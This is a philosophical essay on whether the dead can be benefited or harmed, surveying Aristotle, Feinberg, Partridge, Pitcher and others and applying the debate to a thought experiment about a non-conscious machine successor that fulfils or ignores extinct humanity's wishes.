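# Posthumous preference satisfaction and the value of a non-conscious successor that carries out extinct humanity's wishes

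## What is being compared, and the ideas needed to compare it

Posthumous preference satisfaction occurs when something a person wanted comes about after her death. For example, a woman asks her children to scatter her ashes at sea, and they do so after she dies. Philosophers disagree about whether this does her any good. If it does, it is a posthumous benefit, an event after a person's death that makes her life go better for her. Keeping the ashes in a cupboard would then be a posthumous harm. The dispute belongs to the theory of well-being, the part of ethics about how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Chris Heathwood (2025) reports the impression that most people, when asked, think the dead cannot be benefited or harmed. Yet the same people tend to feel bound by a will or a deathbed promise.

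The debate mostly concerns single deaths, after which other people can carry out the dead person's wish or ignore it. After extinction, every human wish about the future is the wish of a dead person, and no living person is left to act on it. Machines might act on it instead. Writers on artificial intelligence have proposed building successors to humanity, and a successor could conceivably carry out people's wishes without feeling anything. Would that be better than leaving nothing behind, and if so, for whom?

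### Three futures

Suppose the last human generation has no children and dies of old age. Its astronomers want a catalogue of the galaxy's stars, begun centuries earlier, to be finished. The people of one town want their cathedral kept standing, and the poets want their poems read. Many people had looked forward to having grandchildren and wanted them to be happy.

In the *plain ending*, humanity dies out and nothing carries on its projects or wishes. The catalogue ends with the last astronomer's final entry, and the cathedral stands until its roof collapses. In the second future, a non-conscious machine civilization, the *faithful successor*, carries out the extinct humans' wishes and projects. It completes the catalogue, replaces the cathedral's stones as they wear, and goes through the poems line by line. The *indifferent successor* is also a non-conscious machine civilization, but it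 pursues goals unrelated to what humans wanted. It might quarry the cathedral for building material or leave it alone.

The case stipulates that the successors feel nothing, which makes no claim about real machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry mentions the possibility that a theory of well-being covers AI as well as humans and animals, and a machine civilization with good lives of its own would raise quite different questions. Because the successors here feel nothing, any value a faithful successor adds must lie in what it does for the dead or in impersonal value, which makes an outcome better without being good for anyone.

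The comparison rests on two more assumptions. The first is that nobody in the last generation knows which future is coming. An astronomer who expected machines to finish her catalogue might die happier for it, but that comfort would be an ordinary benefit felt during her life, and she would have it even if the machines broke down right after she died. The second assumption, which comes from Heathwood, is that there is no afterlife and people stop existing entirely when they die. If the dead could look on, the cathedral's upkeep could please them in the ordinary way, and the puzzle would disappear.

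### The same people in every future

Arguments about extinction usually concern people who will never be born. In an abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton describes the dominant view as the utilitarian one that postponing extinction matters if it maximizes the net sum of happiness ever enjoyed. Many philosophers object that there is reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. The comparison between the three futures does not depend on resolving this old and difficult dispute.

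The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, sorted choices by their effect on who exists. Different Number Choices affect how many people will ever live, while Same Number Choices affect only who they are. In a Same People Choice, exactly the same people will ever live, whichever option someone takes. Choosing among the three futures is a Same People Choice, because no human lives after the last generation in any of them and the machines are not subjects of well-being. Choosing between extinction and survival, by contrast, is a Different Number Choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry observes that later agents can change neither the number nor the identity of past generations. They may still be able to set back the interests of past people, if those people had interests in what would happen after them.

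The point holds only if the futures diverge late enough. Parfit argued that anyone not conceived within a month of the time when she was in fact conceived would never have existed, and that large policies therefore gradually change who gets born. He asked how many people could truly claim that they would have existed even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Similarly, a humanity that spent two centuries building its successor would have contained different people from a humanity that built none. So the three futures should share one history until the last death and differ only after it, as if a switch had either closed or failed to close. A real decision to build a successor would hardly look like this, but the simplification isolates the value of what happens after everyone has gone.

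### Three families of theory

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of well-being into three kinds, and the division has become standard.

Hedonism identifies well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham held that a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Parfit described a looser version, Preference-Hedonism, on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it while knowing what both are like. Freud, near death, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria, so on this view the clear-headed torment was better for him. Both versions count only what a person can discern from the inside. The dead discern nothing, so at first sight the three futures are equal for everyone who ever lived. Some impure forms of hedonism escape this verdict. Heathwood cites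 one from Fred Feldman, on which a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the thing it is taken in is true. An astronomer's delight in the thought that the catalogue would one day be complete would then have been more valuable if the machines completed it.

According to a desire theory, a person's life goes better when what she wants comes about, whether or not she learns of it. A desire that it stop raining is satisfied if it stops raining, even if nobody feels satisfied. Economists did much to spread the view because they could infer preferences from choices, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. At first sight the theory favours the faithful successor, because the astronomers wanted a finished catalogue and in that future there is one. How the indifferent successor compares with the plain ending depends on what its machines happen to do. If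 they chart every star for their own navigation, then on the simplest form of the theory they have accidentally given the astronomers what they wanted. If they pull down the cathedral centuries before wind and frost would have done so, the townspeople do worse than in the plain ending. But a desire theory need not count every desire, and Parfit would count only desires about one's own life.

On objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods included knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his list of bads included betrayal, slander and deception. What such a theory implies about the three futures depends on what is on the list. Heathwood gives a case in which false belief is a bad. An actor dies expecting a certain director to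 win an Oscar next year, the director loses, and so the actor's life contained one more false belief. Similarly, an astronomer who died convinced that the catalogue would be finished was right if the faithful successor follows her and wrong if nothing does. If the list includes success in one's aims, which T. M. Scanlon took to be part of well-being, finishing the catalogue might benefit her beyond making her belief true. If the list contains only enjoyments and friendships, finishing it would not benefit her.

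Two of the three families of theories leave room for posthumous benefit. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which theory is correct, so appealing to one cannot settle whether the dead can benefit. Heathwood also points out that a verdict about the dead may itself be part of the evidence for or against a theory. Most of the debate has instead focused on two narrower principles.

### The Experience Requirement and the Existence Requirement

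The Experience Requirement is the claim that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects her experience. An event affects her experience if her experience would have been different had the event not happened. The claim is quite appealing. Shelly Kagan asked how anything could benefit a person if it never touches her.

Some well-known cases count against the Experience Requirement. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face. He never finds out, and nothing in his experience changes. If the requirement is correct, he has suffered no misfortune. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its user any experiences she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. Many people judge that a life in the tank would be worse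 for her than a real life that felt exactly the same. Hedonists can answer that these judgments prove little about such a strange case because they come from habits that are useful in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being takes this answer seriously and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine.

Someone who gives up the Experience Requirement may still doubt that the dead can benefit, because Nagel's betrayed man is at least alive. The Existence Requirement is the claim that something can be intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if she exists at that time. The word "intrinsically" is needed because an event can harm someone before he exists. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near a house where a child, Jules, will be born two years later. The dumping harms Jules by causing an illness, which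 is bad in itself and occurs while he exists. In the plain ending, the cathedral falls when none of the people who loved it exists, and none of them will exist later. The same worry applies to benefits. Heathwood assumes that posthumous benefit and posthumous harm are either both possible or both impossible, and writers on the subject move freely between them.

### Good for someone, and a better outcome

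Even if the catalogue's completion is good for the astronomers, a further step is needed to conclude that the world with the faithful successor is better. The well-being entry illustrates the gap with a universe that contains a single Vermeer painting, whose serenity may be good but is not good for the painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* entry calls this non-relative kind of value goodness simpliciter and treats claims that something is good for a person as claims about her welfare. Not everyone accepts both notions. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" can only mean that something is good and that I have it, and Thomas Hurka revived the challenge in 2021. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, finds that the conceptual arguments on both sides have so far been inconclusive.

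The ranking depends heavily on how the two notions connect. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagined that everyone gives up having children in order to live for a thousand years, after which history ends. On what he called the Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so this outcome would not be bad. Parfit thought the principle deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. Applied to the three futures, it makes the ranking depend on whether the dead can benefit. If they cannot, the plain ending is worse for no one and therefore no worse. People who reject the principle can still prefer the faithful successor, but they have to say what is impersonally valuable about it. If their answer is the beauty of a standing cathedral, a successor that preserved old buildings for its own reasons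 would be just as good, and the townspeople's wishes would play no part in explaining the value.

The Strong Pareto axiom runs in the other direction and is less controversial. It follows from the account that Matthew Adler (2024) defends in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, on which the ranking of outcomes depends on how much individuals gain and lose between them. Let w(i, F) be person i's lifetime well-being if the faithful successor follows, and w(i, P) her lifetime well-being in the plain ending. The axiom implies that the future with the faithful successor is better if w(i, F) is at least as high as w(i, P) for every person and higher for at least one. One astronomer who benefits would be enough, provided that nobody loses. Because w covers a whole lifetime, we can apply the axiom without settling when the astronomer benefits.

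However, Strong Pareto applies only when nobody loses, which is a demanding condition. Some of the townspeople may have wanted the cathedral to become a picturesque ruin. When wishes conflict in this way, the principle doesn't rank the outcomes, and ranking them requires weighing the gains against the losses.

### The argument for the faithful successor

The argument that a faithful successor is better for the dead than the plain ending, and by enough to matter, has five steps.

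1. A fulfilled wish can benefit a person who never learns that it came true.
2. Her death does not cancel this.
3. The wish is of a kind that counts towards her well-being.
4. An agent that feels nothing can really fulfil it.
5. The benefit is large enough to matter to the ranking of the futures.

The following sections test these steps. Anyone who holds the Experience Requirement will reject step 1. The Existence Requirement casts doubt on step 2, where the question is whether a dead astronomer differs in any way that matters from a living one whom news can never reach. Steps 3 and 4 may hold for one wish and fail for another. It seems a machine could fulfil the wish for a finished catalogue just by finishing it, but the poets may have wanted a reader whom their poems would move, and a wish for happy grandchildren is about people who exist in none of the three futures. Step 5 can fail even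 if all the others hold. Aristotle allowed that the fortunes of descendants make some difference to the dead, but he thought the difference much smaller than that made by similar events during life.

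## Can the dead be harmed? The argument from Aristotle to 1981

In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discussed a saying of Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, that we should call nobody happy until we have seen the end of his life. Aristotle thought it absurd that anyone should be happy once dead, because he took happiness to be an activity. Solon may have meant only that the dead are safe from misfortune, but Aristotle doubted this too. He remarked that some things seem good or bad for a dead person, just as they can be for a living person who is unaware of them. His examples were a person's reputation and the fortunes of his children and later descendants.

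The comparison created a problem for Aristotle. A family's luck rises and falls for generations, and it would be odd if a dead man's happiness rose and fell with it, but also odd if his descendants' fortunes never affected him. He settled on a weak effect. He thought that denying any effect would be unfriendly and contrary to what most people believe, but that any effect is too slight to make a happy person unhappy, or the reverse. He gave no real argument that the dead are affected at all. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg noted in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) that Aristotle mainly wanted to show that bad luck can tarnish a good life but not destroy it, and took the effect on the dead for granted.

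Aristotle's examples do little to distinguish the three futures. Nobody is born after the last generation, so no descendant fares better under the faithful successor than in the plain ending. Reputation requires someone to think well of the dead, and it is doubtful whether machines that feel nothing can honour anybody. His comparison between the dead and living people who are unaware of what befalls them still applies, and the modern argument starts there.

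Epicurus made the opposing case in his *Letter to Menoeceus* with two claims. The first is that good and evil require awareness, which death takes away. The second is that death has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. He wanted to cure people of the fear of death and was not discussing what happens to their wishes afterward, but both claims apply there too. The first is a precursor of the Experience Requirement and the second of the Existence Requirement. A person can accept one without the other, and can also think Epicurus was wrong about death but right about what follows it. Heathwood points out that a hedonist may consistently hold that death is bad because it cuts off future pleasures, but that nothing that happens later can be bad for the person who died.

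### The argument from unfelt harm

The most important argument for posthumous harm, in Heathwood's judgment, has two premises:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on her experience.
2. If that is possible, then an event that occurs after a person's death can be bad for her.

It follows that posthumous harm is possible. The first premise simply denies the Experience Requirement, and the case for it rests on examples.

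*Death* (Nagel 1970) considers a man whose friends secretly betray him. If he suffers no misfortune, Nagel argued, we must also accept that an executor who ignores a man's will does not injure him, and that a dead author is not injured if everyone comes to believe that his books were really written by his brother, who died in Mexico at twenty-eight. Nagel traced these verdicts to the assumption that every good or evil must be a condition the person is in at a particular moment. Some pleasures and pains are like that, but we often need to know someone's history to tell whether he is unfortunate. Nagel's example is a man who feels cheerful at any given moment but wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants.

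In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) described a man who never learns that someone has spread lies about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. Feinberg argued that the lies still injure the man, because he would be very distressed to find out. If he cared only about avoiding distress, the news should leave him indifferent. His distress makes sense only if he thinks the lies have already damaged something else he cares about, his good name. This is a good argument about what people believe, but a weaker one about what is bad for them, since a person can be upset by a wrong without thinking that it has made his own life go worse.

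Robert Nozick's experience machine avoids that difficulty, because the woman in the tank and a real novelist have exactly the same experiences. People who judge the woman worse off must be counting something besides experience, which could be real activity or the fulfilment of her desire for a real novel. If she lacks real activity, no later event could give the same good to a dead astronomer, because the dead do nothing. If she lacks the fulfilment of her desire, a machine that finishes the catalogue might give the astronomer something of the same kind.

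### The missing subject

Feinberg asked what relevant difference the libelled man's death makes. If lies can harm him while he is alive without his knowing of them, why should he need to know of them to be harmed after he dies?

The obvious answer is that the living man still exists while the lies circulate, and the dead man does not. Heathwood calls this the Problem of the Missing Subject, and it is why the second premise does not follow automatically from the first. *The vulnerability of the dead* illustrates it with a mother who wanted to bring up virtuous citizens. After her death, her children turn out to be layabouts or bank robbers, so her project has failed, but apparently too late to affect her life.

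Nagel suggested that, for certain purposes, time is just another kind of distance. A man's friends can betray him in a city he never visits, so perhaps they can also betray him after his death. On this view, breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. Nagel supported the idea with the case of an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The patient is happy with a full stomach and a dry diaper. If anyone is unfortunate, it is the adult he used to be, and there is some doubt whether that adult still exists.

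The case is ingenious, but it does not extend to the cathedral. The injury struck the adult while he existed and took away years he would otherwise have had. In the plain ending, the townspeople are already dead when the cathedral falls, so its collapse takes no years from them. The comparison with distance has a similar weakness, because a man in another century, unlike a man in another city, may not exist. Nagel does show that a misfortune and its victim need not share a place or time, but he insisted that a loss must belong to someone who exists at some time. Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him, but it was not a misfortune for the children he never had. By this test, the dead astronomers can be victims of later events, but the grandchildren they hoped for cannot.

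### Interests that survive their owners

Feinberg's first solution was to replace the missing person with something else. He began with the lawyers' account of harm, in which harming a person means invading one of his interests. A person has an interest in something if he has a stake in it, meaning that he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Wanting something badly is not enough, since a football fan who has placed no bet may long for his team to win without having any stake in the result. A stake in an ulterior goal usually requires a stable, deep-rooted want that the person can reasonably hope to see fulfilled and can do something about.

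In 1974 Feinberg was cautious about extending this to the dead. He held that only beings with interests can have rights, which excludes mere things. Custodians may repair the Taj Mahal for the sake of a nation's pride or for art lovers, but never for its own sake. A corpse is also a mere thing. Feinberg reasoned that if we owe the dead anything, we must be treating the interests they had in life as somehow surviving them. This might be "a kind of fiction", though one that most living people have good reason to preserve. He also granted that a dead man no longer has any "good" of his own, so someone who keeps a promise to him honours his claim without doing him good. If that is right, a faithful successor could at most honour the astronomers' claims without benefiting them.

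By 1977 Feinberg had dropped this caution. He borrowed a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross between the fulfilment of a want and its satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about. Satisfaction is the pleasant feeling that normally follows when the person believes this has happened. Either can occur without the other, since people can get what they wanted and feel flat, or believe a lie and feel delighted. A person's wants can still be fulfilled after he dies, though he can no longer feel satisfaction. Feinberg thought people mostly care about fulfilment, and he concluded that blocking a person's goal harms his interest whether or not he is disappointed.

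He then proposed that harm is done directly to interests. When Cain punches Abel on the nose, he directly harms Abel's interest in an intact nose, and harms Abel only derivatively, as the owner of that interest. The interests that outlive Abel can still be thwarted, and we can ascribe the harm to him much as we charge a dead man's debts to his estate.

Interests in one's own achievements and enjoyments mostly end at death, while interests in one's reputation, in a cause or in the flourishing of loved ones can survive it. If an astronomer wanted to complete the star catalogue herself, her death ends any chance of that, whatever the machines do. If she wanted somebody or something to complete it, her interest can still be satisfied. Feinberg had also said in 1974 that surviving interests do not last forever. We owe it to the Kennedy brothers not to tell their contemporaries damaging lies about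 them, but we owe Julius Caesar no such protection in the history books. If an interest in reputation lasts only as long as one's contemporaries do, the last generation's interest in its good name ends when its last member dies. An interest in a star catalogue that takes ten thousand years to finish would have to last much longer.

Feinberg told one story in three versions to show that death makes no difference to whether a man's interests can be harmed. A man spends thirty years building up an institution. In the first version, it collapses a month before he dies, and his friends hide the news so that he dies contented. In the second, it flourishes until his death, begins to founder a month later and collapses within a year. In the third, conspirators who had made him solemn promises wait until he is dead and then ruin the institution with lies and betrayals. Feinberg thought it fairly uncontroversial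 that the collapse before death harms the man's interests, and he saw no relevant difference when the collapse comes after it. For readers who could not accept that interests can be victims, he appealed to the third version. He argued that the conspirators broke a promise and so wronged somebody, who could only be the man they promised. He then asked why the dead could not also be harmed if they could be wronged.

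The fallback is open to two objections. Heathwood notes that other facts might explain why we should not act like the conspirators. They broke a promise and perhaps violated the man's rights, and neither of these has to make his life go worse. The fallback also doesn't help with the plain ending, in which wind and frost bring down the cathedral and nobody breaks a promise. Feinberg allowed that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word, so the absence of a culprit does not rule harm out. But it leaves the townspeople in the same position as the founder whose institution simply fails after his death, where whether there is harm depends entirely on whether an interest can outlive the person who had it.

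### Partridge's objection

In 1981 the philosopher Ernest Partridge argued that the dead cannot be harmed. *The interests of the dead* summarizes his argument: an interest needs someone to bear it, and death removes the bearer, so no interests remain after death. To say that we owe something to a dead man is to say, as Partridge put it, "We owe X to P, and there is no P".

Partridge agreed with Feinberg that people want their goals fulfilled, not just a feeling of contentment. But he thought fulfilment loses its point when nobody is left for whom it matters. Once the last astronomer has died, the completion of the catalogue is just something that happens. Feinberg had defined having a stake as standing to gain or lose, and Partridge objected that nothing can add to a finished life or take anything from it. Some relations do outlast death. Solomon Guggenheim, for example, is still the benefactor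 of people who visit his museum. But Partridge argued that having a stake requires someone whom events can affect. For this reason, he thought future people, unlike the dead, can have interests in what we do now. Neither group exists, but we can still change how the lives of future people go.

Partridge's objection seems right about interests that belong to no one. The harm to Abel's nose matters because it is Abel's nose, and an interest with no owner seems no more capable of suffering harm than the Taj Mahal. Feinberg abandoned the idea of such interests in 1984, objecting that it treated each interest as a little person. But later events might still fulfil or defeat the interests a person had while she was alive, and defenders of posthumous harm went on to argue for this view.

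Partridge had more trouble with the secret libel. He admitted he could find no logical difference between a dead man and a living man whom a libel never affects in any way, so he reluctantly accepted that neither is harmed. He thus granted the step from the living to the dead in the argument from unfelt harm, but rejected its premise that unfelt harm is possible.

Partridge thought the contrary intuition arises because we don't quite believe it when we read that a libel will never affect its victim, since gossip travels, and because we know about the lies ourselves and mix our own perspective with the victim's. As evidence, he observed that the harm seems to lessen as the audience becomes more remote, from colleagues in the next state to strangers in Borneo. But the same would happen if people cared more about their colleagues' opinion than about strangers', because the nearby libel would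 then defeat a stronger wish. The observation therefore does not favour his explanation over Feinberg's. His position also has the drawback of implying that Nagel's betrayed man is no worse off for the betrayal.

### A contract with nobody left in it

Partridge held that breaking a promise to a dead person is wrong, but he based this on a social contract among the living rather than on harm to the dead. People can imagine the world after their deaths and care what happens in it, so they make wills and extract promises. They can do this with confidence only if survivors generally keep their word.

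His example was Alfred Nobel. If Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages, Nobel's life would have been no different. But the family would have broken an agreement made with him while he was alive, and would have had less reason to expect others to honour their own wills. If people knew that wills were commonly overturned, few would bother to make long-term bequests, and Nobel might never have planned his prize. The living therefore protect their own plans by respecting those of the dead. Someone at a deathbed need not reason like this. She may just feel that she owes it to the dying man to respect his wishes, a feeling that Partridge claimed the contract justifies.

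Feinberg had said something close to this in 1974. He thought that the practice of honouring wills exists for the sake of the living, although a particular act of honouring one may be for the sake of the dead person. Partridge agreed about the practice but denied that any particular act could be for the sake of the dead person.

This works well while generations keep replacing one another, but it is much less clear that it works for the last people. Suppose the last astronomer promised the second-to-last, before he died, that she would enter his final observations in the catalogue. She has wishes of her own about the future, but nobody will survive her to honour them, so keeping her word protects no practice from which she could benefit. Many people would still think she has some reason to enter the observations. If they are right, Partridge's contract is not the whole explanation. He could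 reply that her loyalty to promises is part of a good moral character. But by his own account, such loyalty must be justified by the kind of society it sustains, and no society remains for hers to sustain.

After her death even this much disappears. The machines feel nothing and have no plans that depend on anyone's good faith, so they gain nothing from the contract. Nor can they weaken anyone's confidence by neglecting the catalogue, because no one is left. Partridge might ask instead what arrangements people would choose while alive, and they might well choose a faithful successor. But they would gain only the assurance of living under that arrangement, and they would have had all of it by the time they died, even if the machines then failed to start. Partridge can still say that breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it, whether or not the practice survives, but in the plain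 ending nobody is left to break one. His contract therefore gives no reason to rank the faithful successor above the plain ending.

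## Pitcher and Feinberg in 1984: harm to the person who was once alive

Partridge had asked how we can owe anything to a person who is not there. Three years later, in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), the philosopher George Pitcher answered that the victim is the person as she was while alive, and she certainly existed. Feinberg took up the same idea in his book *Harm to Others*, published the same year. Heathwood calls it the standard way of dealing with the missing subject.

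### The ante-mortem person

Pitcher distinguished two things we might be referring to when we talk about a dead person. The *post-mortem person* is the dead person as she is now, and if death is the end of us, there is no such person. The *ante-mortem person* is the person as she was while alive. Someone who praises a late mayor's honesty is talking about the ante-mortem mayor, and nobody finds this puzzling.

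Pitcher began his argument about harm with wrongs, because fewer people deny that we can wrong the dead. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017) describes the argument. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend after her death, or falsely accuses her of a crime, plainly wrongs her. The victim can't be the friend after her death, because she no longer exists. Pitcher concluded: "All wrongs committed against the dead are committed against their ante-mortem selves."

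To move from wronging to harming, Pitcher offered a rough definition: an event or state of affairs harms someone when it is contrary to one of his more important desires or interests. People have important desires about what happens after they die, so by this definition events after their deaths can harm them. Pitcher argued that the victim need not find out. If a man cares deeply about his son, the son's death harms the man the moment it happens, even if he learns of it months later or never.

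The cases of wronging show only who the victim is. Whether that person is harmed depends on the definition of harm, and by that definition the cathedral's collapse in the plain ending can harm the townspeople even though it wrongs nobody.

The definition is broad, and Ott objects in *Are There Duties To The Dead?* that under it we could not grade students fairly or break up with anyone without harming them. A defender of Pitcher can accept that harms are common and many are justified. A low grade, for example, can be bad for a student in one respect and still be fair.

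### Making something true without causing it

Pitcher's main example was the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose an inherited condition made this early death certain. Berkeley would have been miserable had he known, but the fact that his son was going to die young was bad for him even if he didn't know it. Now suppose Berkeley died first. He would never have seen William die, but while he lived he would still have had a son who was going to die young. Pitcher thought this would be a misfortune in Berkeley's own life.

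The example is more persuasive than it should be because the boy already had the inherited condition during Berkeley's lifetime, so something was wrong then that Berkeley did not know about. A case more like the unfinished catalogue would be one in which William fell from a horse a year after his father's funeral. Pitcher's view would imply the same verdict, but it would be harder to feel that anything was wrong while Berkeley was alive.

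Critics object that Pitcher's view requires later events to cause earlier ones. Pitcher agreed that backward causation is absurd but denied that his view required it. Writing during Ronald Reagan's presidency, he observed that if the world blew up under the next president, this would make it true that Reagan was already the second-to-last president during his own term, without causing any change in Reagan.

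In Heathwood's more everyday example, Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is the last she will ever smoke. Five years later she smokes another. Smoking the second cigarette makes it true that the first was not her last, but it does not change how the first one burned. Her announcement was about the future, so its truth depends on what she does later.

Heathwood applies the same reasoning to a man called Zed, who wants to be cremated. With days added for clarity, it runs as follows:

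1. On Monday, Zed is alive and wants his body cremated.
2. He dies on Tuesday, and on Friday an undertaker buries him.
3. The burial makes it true that Zed's desire on Monday was one that would go unfulfilled.
4. If a person has at some time a desire that goes unfulfilled, then having it is bad for her at that time.
5. So Zed was worse off on Monday than he would have been if the undertaker had cremated him.

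Step 3 is no stranger than the cigarette example, and step 5 merely applies step 4 to step 3. Heathwood concludes that the argument involves no objectionable backward causation. That seems right, but the argument then depends entirely on step 4, which the cigarette example does not support. Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, makes a similar complaint. He notes that the passing of the year 2019 gave Shakespeare the new status of having been dead for more than 400 years, and defenders of Pitcher struggle to explain how such a change amounts to a real harm. They can answer only by appealing to a theory of well-being on which unfulfilled desires are bad for the people who have them.

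### "All along"

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg no longer held that interests themselves are the victims of harm, because that suggested a "bizarre ontological reification". He instead adopted Pitcher's view that the victim is the person who was once alive. Waluchow (1986), in *Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm*, notes that Feinberg drew heavily on Pitcher's paper before it was published.

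Feinberg was more explicit than Pitcher about when the harm occurs. Suppose Smith devotes himself to a cause that fails after his death. In Feinberg's view, the rest of us then discover that Smith had already been harmed while he was alive. Feinberg wrote that Smith "was playing a losing game" from the time he had invested enough in the cause to make it one of his interests. The harm therefore begins when the interest does, which is why Waluchow called it "preposthumous".

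In one version of Feinberg's story, a founder spends thirty years building an institution that collapses a month before he dies. If a collapse after his death would mean that he had been in a harmed state for decades, this earlier collapse should mean the same. Yet most people would say that things went well for him until the collapse. Waluchow doubts that Feinberg could plausibly explain why the two cases should differ.

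Ott argues that this leads to an absurd conclusion. He imagines identical twins born in 1960, both in perfect health. Mrs White will be paralysed in a gardening accident in 2015, and her sister, Mrs Black, will not. By this reasoning, if Mrs White was always going to lose the use of her legs, she was worse off than her sister even as a child, when no one could have told them apart by examining them. Ott adds that she would be just as badly off in childhood as after the accident.

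That last claim does not follow. On each day of her childhood, Mrs White gets her wish to run about that day. Her daily wishes to walk go unfulfilled after the accident, and the pain and the lost activities also come after 2015. Feinberg has to date only the failure of one early wish about the distant future to her childhood, and that failure may be a very small part of the whole misfortune. He is still committed to saying that two people can match in every present respect and yet differ slightly in how well off they are.

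Ott also objects that if events after a person's death can harm him, events before his birth should be able to as well. Ott has an interest in the safety of innocent people, so Hitler would have harmed him before he was born. Feinberg would reply that a person must already have an interest before anything can defeat it, but Ott finds that restriction arbitrary in a theory that lets a person's interests be defeated when she no longer exists. According to Chan's *David Boonin, Dead Wrong* (2023), the philosopher David Boonin, who defended posthumous harm in a 2019 book, accepts that harm before birth is possible. The three futures share the same past, so the comparison between them does not depend on whether such harm is possible.

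Feinberg's phrase "all along" also seems to commit him to a fixed future. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* objects that if Obama was already the second-to-last president while Trump was in office, no further president could have followed. The objection confuses what will happen with what must happen. If Mia is going to smoke again, it is true today that she will, but she remains free not to. If she were going to resist, it would instead be true today that she won't smoke again.

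Some philosophers think that statements about an open future are neither true nor false until the time comes. They can't say "all along", but Heathwood points out that they don't have to accept backward causation. They can say that Zed's Monday desire becomes unfulfilled on Friday. According to Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, Boonin shows that his own version of the argument works on any combination of views about the nature of time and about when statements are true.

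### After death or before it?

Opponents can put their case as a dilemma, which Heathwood sets out in three premises:

1. If an event after a person's death can harm her, it harms her either after her death or before it.
2. It does not harm her after her death, because nothing can be intrinsically bad for her when she does not exist.
3. It does not harm her before her death, because this would require backward causation.

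If all three premises are true, posthumous harm is impossible. The philosopher Raymond Belliotti, who has written a book on the subject, compared the two options to Scylla and Charybdis. Pitcher and Feinberg reject the third premise, and critics have raised several objections to try to restore it.

Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that Pitcher and Feinberg's view gets blame wrong. If an undertaker's later negligence harms Zed on Monday, then the undertaker seems to be to blame on Monday, days before he has done anything. Belliotti replied that we can date the blame from the act, whatever the date of the harm. Blame generally depends on what a person has done, so a poisoner is to blame once he has put arsenic in the sugar, even if nobody eats any for a month.

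James Stacey Taylor's deeper objection is that harming is causal. *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, a review of his 2012 book of the same title, explains that he accepts applying new descriptions to the dead. If a court proves after a man's death that he was a murderer, we can say that he was a murderer while he lived. But on Taylor's view, a burial can harm Zed only by making him less well off, and nothing that happens on Friday can make a man less well off on the previous Monday.

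Boonin answers with a case in which Carol cheats on Bob, who never finds out. Most readers will say that she harms him immediately, however far away he is. But instantaneous physical causation across a great distance is as impossible as backward causation. If the laws governing physical causes limited harm, they would rule out the harm to Bob too. Pitcher had drawn the same comparison with the father whose son dies far away. Timmerman calls the parallel impeccable, but says it sounds to him like an argument against the desire theory rather than a defence of posthumous harm.

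Taylor could agree with Timmerman because, as a hedonist, he does not think that Carol harms Bob. The charge of backward causation therefore adds little to the dispute. Rejecting unfelt harm already rules out posthumous harm, and people who accept unfelt harm already accept that something can be bad for a person without acting on her.

Taylor does try to explain why a project's failure after death seems bad. He calls something a harm *to* a person if it worsens her experience, and a harm *for* her if it thwarts her interests. The failure of the star catalogue would be a harm for the astronomers, since it defeats something they valued for reasons other than their own welfare, but not a harm to them. This distinction affects the ranking of the futures, although the review suggests it may not be a real one. If completing the catalogue would serve the astronomers' interests without raising their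 well-being, the Strong Pareto axiom gives no reason to rank the faithful successor above the plain ending.

### Does harm have to change its victim?

Christopher Belshaw objected that a person is harmed only if their internal condition is worse than it was or than it would otherwise have been. Walter Glannon similarly required a real change for the worse in a person's bodily or mental properties. The dead have no internal condition, and the astronomers' condition while they were alive is the same whether or not anything later finishes the catalogue. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* compares wronging someone to remembering him, which we can do at any distance, and harming someone to kicking him, which requires him to be there.

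*The vulnerability of the dead* replies with a variation on the legend of Priam, the king of Troy who lived to see the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. Imagine that he dies while their fleet is still at sea, before anyone in Troy suspects an attack. He dies content and in excellent internal condition, but everything he built is about to burn. It seems to make little difference to our judgement of his life whether he died just before the Greeks landed or just after. Belshaw uses the example of an author whose book flops after his death, and stresses that the author's experience is the same whether or not it flops. Defenders of Pitcher don't deny this. They disagree with Belshaw about whether anything besides experience counts, so his example assumes what he needs to prove.

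A second case from the same essay is harder for Pitcher. Vin Gough, a painter who longs for critical acclaim, sells almost nothing and dies poor, convinced that he has failed. A few years later critics hail him as a master. His ambition has come true, yet it sounds strained to say that his miserable life went better than it seemed to. Anyone who argues that a successor could benefit the dead should take this difficulty seriously, because the painter's case, unlike Priam's, concerns benefit rather than harm.

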